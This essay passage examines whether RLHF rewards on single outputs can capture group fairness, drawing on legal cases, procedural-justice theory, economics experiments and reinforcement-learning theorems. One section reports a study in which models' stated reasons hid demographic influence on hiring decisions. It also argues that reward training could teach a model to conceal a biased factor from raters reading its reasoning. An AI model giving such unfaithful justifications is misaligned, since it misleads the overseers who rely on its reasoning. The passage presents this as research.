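The federal appeals court had rejected McCleskey's argument with reasoning that would suit someone who judges decisions one at a time. It said that discretion means people may reach different results in identical cases, and that if each result is within the permitted range, "all are correct in the eyes of the law." On that reasoning, no one could ever have grounds to complain about the decisions on the 250 open files in each group of applicants.

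The Supreme Court upheld the sentence by five votes to four. The trial judge had found serious flaws in the study, but the Court assumed that it was statistically valid. It held that McCleskey still had to prove that the people who decided his case had acted with a discriminatory purpose. An expert on his side had testified that statistics could not show whether the victim's race affected a particular sentence. The majority wrote that where discretion is fundamental to criminal justice, "we decline to assume that what is unexplained is invidious." Justice William Brennan, in dissent, thought the study showed the kind of risk of irrational sentencing that the Court had condemned before. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *35 Years After McCleskey v. Kemp*, Justice Lewis Powell, who wrote the majority opinion, later named it as the case in which he most wished he had voted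 differently.

The majority gave several reasons for treating employers differently. One employer's decisions over time can reveal a consistent policy, whereas the Baldus study combined the decisions of hundreds of separate juries. Job qualifications give a common standard for comparing candidates, while a jury in a capital case may consider anything relevant about the defendant or the crime. An employer can explain its figures, but courts do not make jurors testify about their motives. The first two reasons suggest that a language model is more like the trucking company than Georgia's juries, because the same model writes all 1,000 letters and can compare every applicant against the requirements of the same job.

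The majority also worried that McCleskey's argument had no natural limit. If a racial disparity could overturn a sentence, someone might bring a similar claim about defendants' facial features or their lawyers' sex. Anyone who judges fairness by patterns faces this problem. There are so many ways to divide 1,000 applicants into two groups of 500 that, even under a fair lottery, a determined search would find a division with a gap of at least 12 points.

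The choice of groups can reverse the apparent direction of a bias. In the Georgia data, 4% of black defendants received a death sentence, compared with 7% of white defendants. Someone who looked only at the defendant's race might have concluded that the system favoured black people. The difference arose because most black defendants were accused of crimes against black victims, and juries rarely imposed death sentences in those cases.

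## The view that fairness lies in how a decision is reached

Suppose an official is in charge of the lottery for 540 recommendations among the 1,000 applicants. The official pretends to hold the draw but picks friends and their relatives, taking care to choose 270 people from each group. Everyone on the list deserves to be there, and the group gap is zero. The other 460 applicants can still complain, because they never had the chance the employer promised them.

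Comparing the official's friends with everyone else would expose the favouritism only if someone knew who the friends were. A witness to the fake draw would not need to make that comparison. On a procedural view of fairness, the official wronged the applicants by faking the draw, whatever list came out of it.

### Three kinds of procedural justice

Rawls classified procedures by how they relate to just results, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in its entry on justice. In perfect procedural justice, people can define a just result without referring to the procedure, and the procedure guarantees that result. For example, if everyone should get an equal slice of a cake, the person who cuts it should take the last slice. She will then cut evenly to avoid getting a small one.

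Imperfect procedural justice has a standard for the result that is separate from the procedure, but the procedure only tends to meet it. A criminal trial should convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, but even a careful one sometimes fails.

Pure procedural justice has no standard for judging a result apart from the procedure that produced it. For example, when neither of two teams has a claim to start a game, they toss a coin. Whichever team starts, the result is fair only because the toss decided it.

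How much an observer can learn about a procedure's fairness from its result depends on the kind of procedure. She can check whether a cake was divided fairly by looking at the slices. She can learn less about a trial's fairness from the verdict, even if she knows who committed the crime, because a court may convict a guilty man after refusing to hear his witnesses. She can learn almost nothing about whether a coin toss was honest from seeing which team starts the game.

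When someone clearly merits a recommendation, a rater with the file can check the letter's conclusion, as with a verdict. But when the file could support recommending the person or not, and recommendations are scarce, the choice is more like the coin toss.

### Honest and rigged draws

A coin toss justifies a result only if someone actually tosses a fair coin. It isn't enough that a fair toss could have produced the same result. A fair toss and a rigged one can therefore lead to identical letters about the same applicant, and a reader can't tell from the letters which result was reached fairly.

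Repeated results can reveal a crude fraud. Suppose a spectator thinks there is a 1% chance that a referee's coin always lands heads. Such a coin is twice as likely as a fair one to land heads, so the spectator's suspicion should rise to about 2% after one head and about 56% after seven in a row. But a careful cheat could choose every result in advance and make the sequence look random, just as the official balanced the two groups.

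Some philosophers think that whether a result is fair depends only on its history. The encyclopedia describes Robert Nozick's theory of property, which holds that a distribution is just if everyone acquired their holdings legitimately, for example through gifts or voluntary contracts. On this theory, two towns could have the same distribution of wealth and only one be just, because in the other the rich stole what they have.

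According to the encyclopedia, most philosophers judge a procedure largely by the results it tends to produce, but procedures can also wrong people directly, by giving them no proper chance to make their case or by demanding humiliating personal information. A model that required every applicant's medical history might write more accurate letters and still treat applicants badly. If only results mattered, a large enough set of decisions would show whether a procedure was fair, with little need to examine the procedure itself.

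### Leventhal's rules

In 1976, the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six rules that people use to judge whether a procedure is fair. The table applies them to the letter-writing model and lists the evidence that could reveal a violation.

| Rule | In one letter and its file | In the process | In many cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: rely on correct information | False statements | Facts that the model ignored | More errors about one group |
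| Ethicality: respect basic moral standards | Lies or needless private details | Improper ways of obtaining information | – |
| Bias suppression: keep out prejudice and self-interest | Open prejudice | Hidden use of a person's group | Different rates for similar people |
| Correctability: allow people to challenge mistakes | – | No route of appeal | Appeals that never succeed |
| Representativeness: consider the concerns of everyone affected | – | Criteria set without consulting applicants | – |
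| Consistency: use the same method for everyone | – | Different methods for different people | Different treatment of similar files |

A rater with one letter can partly check the first three rules but can't check the last three. For bias suppression, the rater sees only prejudice that the model puts into words. Seeing many cases would help the rater check consistency, but it wouldn't show whether anyone had asked applicants what the criteria should be.

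### Evidence that people care about procedures

Economists have tested whether people object to unfair procedures even when the result is the same. Many of these experiments use the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Rejecting an offer costs the second player money, so it is a more convincing sign of objection than a complaint in a survey.

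In *Fair Procedures*, Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2005) concluded from such games that people distinguish the fairness of a procedure from the fairness of an allocation, although the two are linked. *Everyone Wants a Chance* (Grimalda, Kar and Proto, 2012) describes one of their comparisons, in which some proposers could offer either an equal split or a particular unequal one. Other proposers chose between the same unequal split and a lottery that gave both players the same chance of winning everything. Players responded to the unequal offer almost the same way in both versions, so the lottery seems to have served as a substitute for the equal split.

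In the second comparison, a computer drew the offers at random. Players rejected offers significantly more often when the lottery strongly favoured the proposer than when it was unbiased. They responded differently to the same division of money because of the odds behind it, which someone who saw only the division would have had no reason to do.

People also reject offers to punish greed. In an experiment from *Fairness overrides reputation*, 45 psychology students knew that a coin flip would decide whether the proposer offered an 8-to-2 split or an equal one. They rejected the 8-to-2 split less often than participants in an earlier experiment, where the proposer chose it. The students may have done so because they liked the fair draw or because they had no one to blame. Blame is a weaker explanation for the results of Bolton and colleagues, because a computer, not the proposer, chose the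 offer under both lotteries.

Grimalda and colleagues moved the lottery earlier, using it to decide who would be the proposer, usually the more profitable role. One player's chance of getting that role was 50%, 80%, 99% or 100%, depending on the version. The more unequal the chances, the less willing players were to accept a given offer. Even a 1% chance of becoming the proposer made people significantly more willing to accept than no chance. Players also accepted extremely unequal chances in a single round if their opportunities evened out over 20 rounds, so their view of the procedure in one round could depend on the procedures in earlier and later rounds.

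People also value having a say. In *Procedural Justice in Simple Bargaining Games*, Shor (2009) gave proposers $10 to divide and let them decide whether the other player could reject the division. A proposer who kept full control was guaranteed any division they wanted, including a generous one. Yet 33 of 54 online participants and 26 of 52 students gave the other player the power to reject. Some may have wanted to avoid looking selfish. To test this, Shor let other participants opt out without the second player ever learning of it, and many still gave that player a say.

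A concern for fair procedures doesn't always change what people do. Kurz, Orland and Posadzy (2017), in *Fairness versus efficiency*, studied a game in which a pair of players needed one volunteer. The volunteer earned 5 points and the other player earned 10, but both earned nothing if nobody volunteered. In some sessions, a computer recommended who should volunteer. It either divided the task equally or gave it to the same player in 27 of 30 rounds. If everyone obeyed, the unequal arrangement gave the favoured player an average of 9.5 points per round and the other player 5.5. Some of the 216 participants received no recommendations. The rest followed equal and unequal recommendations about equally often. Disobeying would usually have cost both players money, so their obedience does not show that they thought the arrangement was fair.

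In all these games, the experimenters told participants how the procedure worked. The results are good evidence that people have views about procedures, and training could in principle draw on those views. But the results give no reason to expect a rater to detect an unfair procedure from its output.

### Which facts a decision may use

People can also judge a procedure from a description of the information it uses. Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, surveyed 576 Americans about COMPAS, the reoffending software. Participants read that judges in Broward County, Florida, used a computer program to help decide who could go free on bail before trial. For each of ten kinds of information, they rated on a seven-point scale whether it was fair to use. These are the answers of the 196 participants recruited through Amazon's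 Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks:

| Information about the defendant | Fair to use | Unfair to use |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of job and living situation | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
| Safety of neighbourhood | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
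| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% |
| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

The remaining answers were neutral. The other 380 participants, whom a survey company recruited to resemble the US population, ranked the ten items similarly but agreed less with one another.

A majority of the Mechanical Turk group objected to five of the ten inputs, although the ten did not include race or sex. In a pilot survey, people most often based their judgments on whether the information was relevant, a reason that appeared in 74% of answers. Whether the information was reliable and whether it pointed to a cause of the outcome each appeared in more than 40%. People also considered whether the information was private and whether defendants had any choice about it.

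Grgić-Hlača and colleagues then asked participants to rate each kind of information on eight such properties. A single statistical model predicted from a person's ratings whether that person would call an input fair, with 88% accuracy for the Mechanical Turk group and 87% for the other. This suggests that people weigh the properties in similar ways but disagree about the facts, such as whether living in a dangerous neighbourhood makes someone more likely to break bail.

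These answers are useful for training because they concern the rule rather than the score it gives any one defendant. A risk score of 7 out of 10 looks the same whether it comes from a defendant's own convictions or from his friends' arrests. Someone who knew the source could accept the first score and object to the second.

A decision can still be unfair even if people approve of every input. The two properties most closely tied to discrimination were whether using the information would harm a protected group and whether belonging to such a group could cause the trait it describes. Participants disagreed strongly about both, and neither significantly improved predictions of their fairness judgments. If the police arrest members of one group more often for the same conduct, a program that used only criminal history would disadvantage that group despite widespread approval.

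### Asking the model for its reasons

Raters could better judge how a model reached a decision if they saw its written reasoning as well as its answer, although that reasoning may leave out what drove the decision. Many language models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a rater read there that the model had marked an applicant down for her address, the rater could reject the letter even if it never mentioned the address.

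In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested this with hiring decisions. They gave models real résumés from the information technology sector, changed the names to suggest a black or white, male or female candidate, and asked each model to decide whether to interview the person. The prompts also included one of four instructions against bias, such as a warning that discrimination in either direction would have legal consequences.

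With simple prompts, these instructions kept the gaps close to zero. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Gaps in interview rates then reached 12 percentage points, the same as in the letter-writing example. For one open model, Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap grew from 2 points to 11. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured black candidates over white ones and women over men.

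Three leading commercial models had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no, but no measurable gap when they wrote a short justification first. The gap came back when the prompt told them to accept only candidates in about the top 10%. Karvonen and Marks searched the justifications for words about race and gender and had OpenAI's GPT-4o review them. Neither check found race or gender mentioned as a factor.

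They looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model trained to reason at length. In one setting it favoured black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. For 63 résumés, its decision changed when the name and pronouns did, but the reasoning never cited demographics as a factor. Some of these changes may have been due to chance if the model's answers vary from run to run, but chance would not consistently favour the same groups. Nothing in the text showed which changes were due to chance and which to bias.

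One résumé described about 20 years of technical work, mostly for the military, and a degree in electrical engineering. The model recommended an interview when the name on it was Tamika Williams, but not when it was Todd Baker. Both responses praised the candidate's experience and leadership but raised concerns about the government background, the résumé's format and the lack of newer technology. The response for Williams concluded that the skills would transfer, while the one for Baker concluded that the same weaknesses probably kept the candidate out of the top tier. A rater could reasonably approve either response, because the résumé supported both conclusions.

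The researchers found the bias by comparing matched pairs, not by reading the explanations. They suggest that written reasoning may be more informative when a task is too hard to do without it. A model that has to work through a long calculation in writing will probably reveal the steps it depends on. A model can screen a résumé without this work, so it can reach a decision in some other way and then write a plausible justification. They tested models available in mid-2025, and newer ones may have smaller gaps or give more accurate explanations.

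Training on raters' judgments of the reasoning could make this problem worse. Suppose a model relies on home addresses for group B and sometimes mentions this in its reasoning. Raters will reject the passages that mention addresses, so the reward model will learn to score such passages low. The trained model could then get more reward by no longer using addresses, but it could get just as much by still using them and writing about exam results instead, and the raters' choices would be the same either way.

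Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can also examine the process there. Karvonen and Marks gave four open models a separate set of invented scenarios and recorded their internal activity, which consists of the numbers a model computes while reading a prompt. They averaged the activity separately for prompts about black people and prompts about white people, and used the difference between the averages as a direction representing race. They did the same for gender. While the models screened résumés, the researchers shifted the activity along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups. This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1.

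The same adjustment worked when the résumés gave no name and the only clue to race was membership of a college alumni network, such as that of Morehouse, a historically black college. This is strong evidence that something related to race had influenced the decisions, whatever reasons the models might have given. The adjustment reduced the models' general ability slightly, lowering their scores on a broad test of knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. But the method can only remove the influence of traits that someone has thought to look for, and Karvonen and Marks looked for only two, each with two categories.

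## Whether a reward for single outputs can express a group-level aim

RLHF turns raters' judgments into scores for individual outputs. A policy's expected reward is an average of those scores, and some group-level aims cannot be written as such an average. This limit is mathematical, so it would remain even with perfect raters and unlimited comparisons.

### Why a mixture of two policies never scores best

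Suppose all 1,000 applicants have open files, which could support either letter. One policy recommends all 500 people in group A and nobody in group B. A second policy does the reverse. Each has a gap of 100 points. An even mixture of the two gives every applicant a 50% chance of a recommendation. Its expected gap is zero, and the actual gap would usually be small. Anyone who cares about group fairness would prefer the mixture to either policy alone.

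No reward for single outputs matches that preference. Write p(x) for the share of prompts that are x, and π(y | x) for the probability that the policy answers prompt x with output y. The expected reward is then

J(π) = Σₓ p(x) Σᵧ π(y | x) r(x, y)

To mix two policies, follow π₁ with probability λ and π₂ with probability 1 − λ on each prompt. Every probability in the formula becomes λπ₁(y | x) + (1 − λ)π₂(y | x). The formula only multiplies these probabilities by fixed numbers and adds up the results, so

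J(mixture) = λJ(π₁) + (1 − λ)J(π₂)

If the first policy's average reward is 0.6 per letter and the second's is 0.8, their even mixture averages 0.7. An average never exceeds the larger of two numbers, so the mixture's reward cannot be higher than both policies' rewards, and it equals the higher one only when the two are the same. The proof assumes nothing about the reward except its inputs, so the reward may depend on the applicant's group, and the model that computes it may be any size.

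A reward can express the gap in one direction. If it gives 2 for recommending someone from group A, −2 for recommending someone from group B and 0 for any cautious letter, its expected value is group A's recommendation rate minus group B's. Reversing the signs would train the model to shrink a gap that favours group A, but the reward would keep rising after the gap reached zero, until the model recommended only group B. Fairness concerns the size of the gap in either direction. That size is 100 percentage points for each of the two one-sided policies and zero for an even mixture of them, so the mixture's gap is not the average of theirs.

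A reward for single outputs can still express many group-level aims. If every applicant merits a recommendation, a reward of 1 for each recommendation is enough to close the gap. The difficulty arises when files are open or recommendations are scarce. The proof also covers only expected reward. Because the KL penalty is not linear, training with it can produce a random policy, but the penalty favours the reference model's rates, whether or not they were fair.

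### One treat and two children

Economists discussed this problem long before language models existed. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, used it against an argument for utilitarianism by John Harsanyi. In Diamond's case, two people would benefit equally from one indivisible good. In the version associated with Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, a parent has one treat and two children. The parent doesn't mind which child gets the treat, but would rather toss a coin than choose. Broome's rule that equal claims to an indivisible good should get equal chances supports the toss.

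Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, identify state dominance as the assumption that this preference violates. It requires two options to be equally good if they lead to equally good outcomes however events turn out. Whichever child wins the coin toss, the result is as good as giving the treat to the first child outright, so under state dominance the toss cannot be better than doing that.

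The independence axiom, a central assumption of expected utility theory, has the same consequence. If X is at least as good as Y, the axiom requires a coin flip between X and Z to be at least as good as a coin flip between Y and Z. Let X be the second child getting the treat, and let Y and Z both be the first child getting it. The parent is indifferent between X and Y, so the parent must also be indifferent between tossing the coin and giving the treat to the first child. Expected reward obeys the axiom because, like expected utility, it is a sum of values weighted by their probabilities.

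The conflict doesn't depend on a strong taste for coin tosses. Fudenberg and Levine (2010), in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, derive it from a much weaker condition. They consider one person's preferences over pairs (m, y), where m is money for "me" and y is money for "you", and over fair coin flips between two such pairs. Their condition of *ex ante fairness for you* holds if there are amounts m₁ < m₂ and y₁ < y₂, and another pair (m*, y*) with m* > m₂ and y* < y₁, such that

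- (m₂, y₁) is at least as good as (m₁, y₂), but
- a flip between (m*, y*) and (m₁, y₂) is strictly better than a flip between (m*, y*) and (m₂, y₁).

In their example, a person is content to keep 8 and leave the other person 5, although she could choose 7 each. But if a coin is tossed and heads would give her 1,000 and the other person nothing, she strictly prefers that tails give them 7 each. The chance of a very unequal result in her favour makes her more generous on tails. A mirror-image condition, *ex ante fairness for me*, describes someone who takes more for herself on one side of the coin because she would do badly on the other.

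Neither fairness condition is compatible with independence, even if independence has to hold only for fair coin flips. Independence requires the ranking of the two pairs to stay the same whatever the coin's other outcome is, while each fairness condition requires the ranking to change in at least one case. The theorem therefore applies even to someone whose concern for fairness affects the ranking in only one case.

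The theorem still applies when the score includes a penalty for inequality. Fudenberg and Levine examine five leading economic models of social preferences, including one by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt that subtracts something from a person's payoff whenever two people receive different amounts. All five violate ex ante fairness when extended to lotteries by averaging utility. Averaging incomes before measuring inequality gives a different answer. For example, if a single coin toss decided whether to recommend all of group A or all of group B, the average size of the gap between the groups' recommendation rates would be 100 percentage points, but the gap between their average rates would be zero.

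People may also care about which results occur together. Fleurbaey (2006), in *Assessing risky social decisions*, discusses three lotteries for two people, Ann and Bob. With recommendations as the prize and a reward of 1 for each, they compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Heads | Tails | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann for certain | Ann only | Ann only | 1 |
| Ann or Bob | Ann only | Bob only | 1 |
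| Both or neither | Ann and Bob | Nobody | 1 |

Fleurbaey finds it intuitive that "Ann for certain" is the worst arrangement and "both or neither" is the best. Tossing a coin between Ann and Bob gives Bob a chance, and "both or neither" gives them the same chances without leaving one worse off than the other. All three arrangements have the same expected reward, and changing the reward for each recommendation wouldn't produce the intuitive order. If recommending Bob earned a higher reward than recommending Ann, "Ann or Bob" would beat "Ann for certain", but recommending Bob for certain would beat both. No choice of rewards can give "Ann or Bob" and "both or neither" different expected rewards, because each person has a 50% chance of being recommended in both.

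Fudenberg and Levine prove a second theorem about this kind of concern, which they call *ex post fairness*. A person's preferences have this property if, for some lower and higher amounts, the person strictly prefers a coin flip in which both people get their higher amounts together to one in which each gets the higher amount only when the other gets the lower. The theorem assumes that it makes no difference which side of the coin brings which result, and that preferences about one's own prospects do not depend on how those prospects line up with the other person's. Under these assumptions, no transitive preferences satisfy ex post fairness. A reward that adds up scores for separate letters satisfies both assumptions, so it cannot express this concern either.

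### Counterparts in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually concerns a sequence of choices. At each step the model is in some state, takes an action and receives a reward. A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action, not on how the model got there. Writing one letter is the simplest case. The application is the state, the letter is the action, and the sequence ends after that one step.

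Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that expected reward in longer sequences is still linear, this time in how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. They also show that a set of policies can be the optimal set exactly when it consists of all policies that choose only from a fixed list of actions in each state. If rock, paper and scissors are all on the list, always playing rock is optimal too, so no Markov reward makes playing each with equal probability the unique optimum. Similarly, any reward that makes a 50% chance of a recommendation optimal for an open file makes 0% and 100% optimal as well.

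This theorem assumes a single numerical reward, an environment that follows fixed rules, and a model that maximises only expected reward. The environment does not adapt to the model, whereas a human opponent would soon start playing paper against someone who always played rock.

Training rarely finds the best policy, so Skalse and Abate also ask when a reward can rank all policies correctly. A Markov reward can reproduce a ranking that combines several objectives only if the ranking comes from a fixed weighted sum of them. They describe this as an extension of Harsanyi's theorem to reinforcement learning. The theorem rules out ranking policies by how well they treat the worse-treated group, unless the same group does worst under every policy. In the earlier example, such a ranking would place the mixture above both one-sided policies, because the lower of the two recommendation rates is 50%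 for the mixture and 0% for each of the others. The theorem also rules out most rankings of the form "write the best letters you can, provided that some other measure reaches a threshold". Other training algorithms can pursue such aims without reducing them to one reward.

The problem also arises without randomness. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers only deterministic policies, which always do the same thing in the same state. One of its tasks has two states and two actions, and the agent must take a different action in each state. For the letter-writing model, this might mean recommending either Ann or Bob, but not both, and writing the other a cautious letter. Let b be the extra reward for recommending Bob instead of writing him a cautious letter. Recommending only Ann earns more than recommending both only if b is negative, and recommending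 only Bob earns more than recommending neither only if b is positive, so no reward can satisfy both conditions.

The same argument shows that a reward for single outputs cannot express the opposite aim of treating Ann and Bob alike. The value of b must be positive for "both" to beat "Ann only", but negative for "neither" to beat "Bob only". If Ann and Bob are a matched pair, two applicants whose files differ only in the name, a reward can favour recommending both or recommending neither, but it cannot rank both of these outcomes above recommending only one of them. Abel and colleagues give a larger example, in which an agent on a grid may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one. Leventhal's rule of consistency has this form when several hiring standards are acceptable but the employer must apply the same one to everybody.

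A developer can avoid this problem by picking a single standard. Skalse and Abate note that a Markov reward can make any one deterministic policy the unique optimum, if the policy depends only on the current state. A reward could therefore favour one list of 270 people from each group. It would then score other equally fair lists lower, and someone would have to decide who was on the favoured list.

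Such failures also occur in randomly generated tasks. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, no reward existed for some of the sets, and failures became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random tasks don't show how often a reward can't express a real aim, and the analysis assumes finite environments, deterministic policies and rewards that ignore history. Within those limits, the paper gives an efficient method for finding a suitable reward or showing that none exists.

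### Why not toss again?

These results would matter less if the parent's preference for a coin toss were a mistake. Suppose the toss favours the first child. The parent still has one treat and two equally deserving children, so if tossing was better than choosing before, it should be better now. It seems the parent should toss again every time, so neither child ever gets the treat. Fleurbaey reports that the economist Peter Hammond pressed this objection.

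Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, answer that another toss would make the chances unequal. Suppose the parent accepts the result if the second child wins but tosses again if the first child wins. The second child's overall chance is then 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and the first child's is 1/4. If the parent instead planned to toss again whoever won the first toss, the chances would be equal, but they already are with one toss. Bradley and Stefánsson consider their answer compatible with another explanation, that the toss gives the winner a right to the treat.

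The answer works only if the parent may take the first toss into account. Hammond's objection assumes that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. According to *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990), Machina replied that this assumption is essentially independence applied over time, which is the principle in dispute. Fleurbaey describes a similar response by Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal, who let decisions depend on the past. A parent who remembers the toss can make a plan and keep to it. If the state leaves out the toss, a Markov reward gives the same score for handing over the treat whether or not the toss took place.

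Fleurbaey has a different objection to Diamond and compares a coin toss to a device with the winner's name written on it. An impartial observer doesn't care whose name it is, so it should make no difference whether anyone can read it. The way someone tosses a coin likewise determines how it will land, so the toss only creates the illusion that either child might win. An observer who knew everything would see the toss as no better than choosing a child directly, as long as the choice was impartial. Fleurbaey accepts that choosing Ann because of a family connection would be worse.

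If he is right, a reward doesn't need to favour coin tosses for their own sake. But his argument doesn't help with group gaps, since an observer who read all 1,000 letters would still find that one group had received more recommendations. He also argues that his approach is compatible with a dislike of unequal results, but a reward for single letters cannot express the resulting preference for "both or neither" over "Ann or Bob".

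### Adding information to the outcome

Another reply, which Bradley and Stefánsson attribute to Broome, among others, keeps the axioms but describes the outcomes differently. If a fair toss makes a difference, then "the first child gets the treat after a fair toss" and "the first child gets the treat because the parent picked her" are different outcomes. Suppose that, for either child, getting the treat after a fair toss is worth 1.2 and getting it because of the parent's choice is worth 1. The toss then has an expected value of 1.2, which is higher than the value of picking either child, so preferring the toss breaks no axiom.

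Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this reply, but point out that it leaves open how to redescribe the outcomes and whether one can do so without contradiction. Fleurbaey adds that once outcomes include their history, the independence axiom rules out very little, because almost any preference will satisfy it under some description.

To use a new description of the outcome, a reward model needs another input. Its score changes from r(x, y) to r(x, y, h), where h contains facts that are in neither the application nor the letter. To reflect a concern for equal chances, h must include the applicant's chance of a recommendation. Bradley and Stefánsson suggest that chances may have diminishing value, so that a 50% chance of something is worth more than half as much as having it for certain. If a chance p were worth √p, giving two people a 50% chance each would be worth about 1.41 in total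 (0.71 each), compared with 1 for giving one person certainty.

The letter doesn't show this chance. A developer could estimate it by having the model write 100 letters about the same applicant and counting the recommendations. If the true rate were 50%, the estimate would have a standard error of 5 percentage points. Using this estimate to score each letter would make the score depend on the policy that wrote it, so the linearity proof would no longer apply. The KL penalty already depends on the policy in this way.

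The added information also has to come from a record that the policy cannot write. If the reward model gives a higher score to letters that say the draw was fair, the policy can increase its reward by saying so in every letter, even when it wasn't.

In the extreme case, h contains all 1,000 letters, and the reward for every letter is the negative of the size of the gap. The mixture then scores far better than either one-sided policy. Such a reward can express any aim about the collection, but it is now a judgment of the whole set, shared by every letter.

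### Fairness that depends on the past

Some aims need only a summary of earlier decisions. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of distributing 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. Under the first, one country receives 20,000 doses in each of the first two months, and the other receives the same in each of the last two. Under the second, both receive 10,000 every month. Each country ends up with 40,000 doses either way, but the first plan makes one of them wait. The final totals don't show this wait, and nobody could judge a particular shipment without knowing about the earlier ones.

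Alamdari and colleagues add a memory to the state. When a baker hands out doughnuts one at a time, for example, the memory can hold the number each child has already received. A reward based on the current state can then favour giving the next doughnut to the child who has had the fewest. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory is enough exactly when the measure of how well each person has fared has a finite number of possible values and when a machine with a fixed number of internal states can compute the current value from the history. A total over 1,000 letters meets this condition, but an unlimited running total does not.

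After each letter, the developer could give the letter-writing model a reward of −|D|, where D is the number of recommendations so far for group A minus the number for group B. If D is 3 and the next applicant is from group B, a recommendation gets −2 and a cautious letter gets −3. The model can respond to D only if it receives D as an input. A model that recommended nobody would also get the maximum reward, so the developer would need a second aim. In a simulated lending problem, Alamdari and colleagues used a similar score for the difference in loans between two groups and also required the bank to make a profit of at least 10%. All the methods they tested reached the profit target, but some produced fairer lending than others.

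A counter of this kind creates a new problem for individual fairness, because each letter now depends on who applied earlier. Two applicants from group B with identical files could get different letters if D was 3 when the first applied and −3 when the second did.

Giving a model memory of its past decisions doesn't solve Diamond's case either. Alamdari and colleagues score a whole policy by averaging its fairness score over the histories it might produce. That average is linear, so the proof about mixtures applies to histories as well as to letters. With one doughnut and two children, a measure of the final counts that treats the children equally gives a coin toss the same score as choosing either child. Counting past recommendations helps a model even out results over many decisions, but the counts don't show what chances anyone had.

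Long histories bring practical difficulties too. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, point out that a running total can grow without limit, so the model keeps meeting values it has never seen in training. They propose fading memories instead:

Zₜ = γZₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Here uₜ is what a person receives at step t, Zₜ is the remembered total, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If nobody receives more than 1 per step, a γ of 0.99 keeps the total below 100 however long the process runs. With that γ, an amount received loses half its weight in the total after about 69 steps.

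Kumar and Yeoh tested this in a simulation with ten recipients and two items to allocate at each step. Two recipients consistently had more use for the items, so a policy that maximised only immediate benefit would keep favouring them. Models with complete memories learned to share fairly when episodes lasted up to 500 steps, but in episodes of 10,000 steps they did no better than models with no memory. Models with fading memories still kept inequality low, although the best value of γ depended on the measure of fairness.

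Forgetting past decisions is a moral choice as well as a technical one. With a γ of 0.99, a decision made 500 steps ago has less than 1% of its original weight. Kumar and Yeoh cite evidence that people, too, give less weight to distant events and forgive old wrongs more readily, but this doesn't show that an applicant the model passed over 500 letters ago no longer has a valid complaint. Complete memory also has a drawback. In their example, Alice receives items alone for ten steps before Bob arrives. A policy that equalises lifetime totals would then make her wait while Bob catches up, although nobody had treated him unfairly.

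### What a score can express and what comparisons can teach

Most methods for learning from preferences fit a single Markov reward, and Skalse and Abate warn that this form will often be wrong for what people want. Suppose raters compare whole policies, and 90% prefer the even mixture to the policy favouring group A, while 90% also prefer it to the policy favouring group B. A developer fits a reward for single letters to these choices using the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts them from differences in expected reward. The mixture's expected reward must lie halfway between those of the other two policies, so any change that raises its predicted success against one lowers it against the other. The best fit therefore gives all three policies the same expected reward and predicts that raters will choose the mixture 50% of the time. Collecting more comparisons would not move that figure to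 90%, because no reward for single letters can represent the raters' preference.

A reward model may also fail to learn a group-level aim that it could express. A developer could give it the counter D as an input, which would allow it to favour whichever group was behind. But suppose the raters still see only one open file and two letters, and choose the recommendation half the time. Because they don't know D, their choices will be the same whether it is 3 or −3, and a reward model trained on those choices will learn to ignore it. If the developer showed D to the raters as well, they might choose differently, and the same reward model could learn from the difference.

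## Whether people notice unfairness one case at a time

Raters usually see cases one at a time, with no running count of past decisions. Since the 1980s, psychologists have tested whether people who see decisions this way notice discrimination that is obvious when all the decisions are shown in one table.

### Salaries in pairs and in tables

In a 1986 experiment, the psychologist Faye Crosby and her colleagues showed male Yale undergraduates the jobs and salaries of men and women at an invented company, and told them to look for unfairness. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Brain’s Use of Shortcuts Can Be a Route to Bias* (1995), the researchers had set the women's salaries at 80% of what men in similar positions earned. When the students saw the employees in pairs, one man and one woman, they noticed nothing unfair. When they saw all the salaries together, they easily spotted the pattern.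 Crosby compared the failure to an optical illusion rather than attributing it to sexism.

In *Women acknowledge presence of workplace discrimination; rarely believe it applies to them*, Gilbert describes later experiments with an invented company whose ten departments all discriminated. Half the students saw everyone's sex, performance and salary in one large table, while the other half saw the same data one department at a time. Students who saw the single table were much more likely to spot the discrimination.

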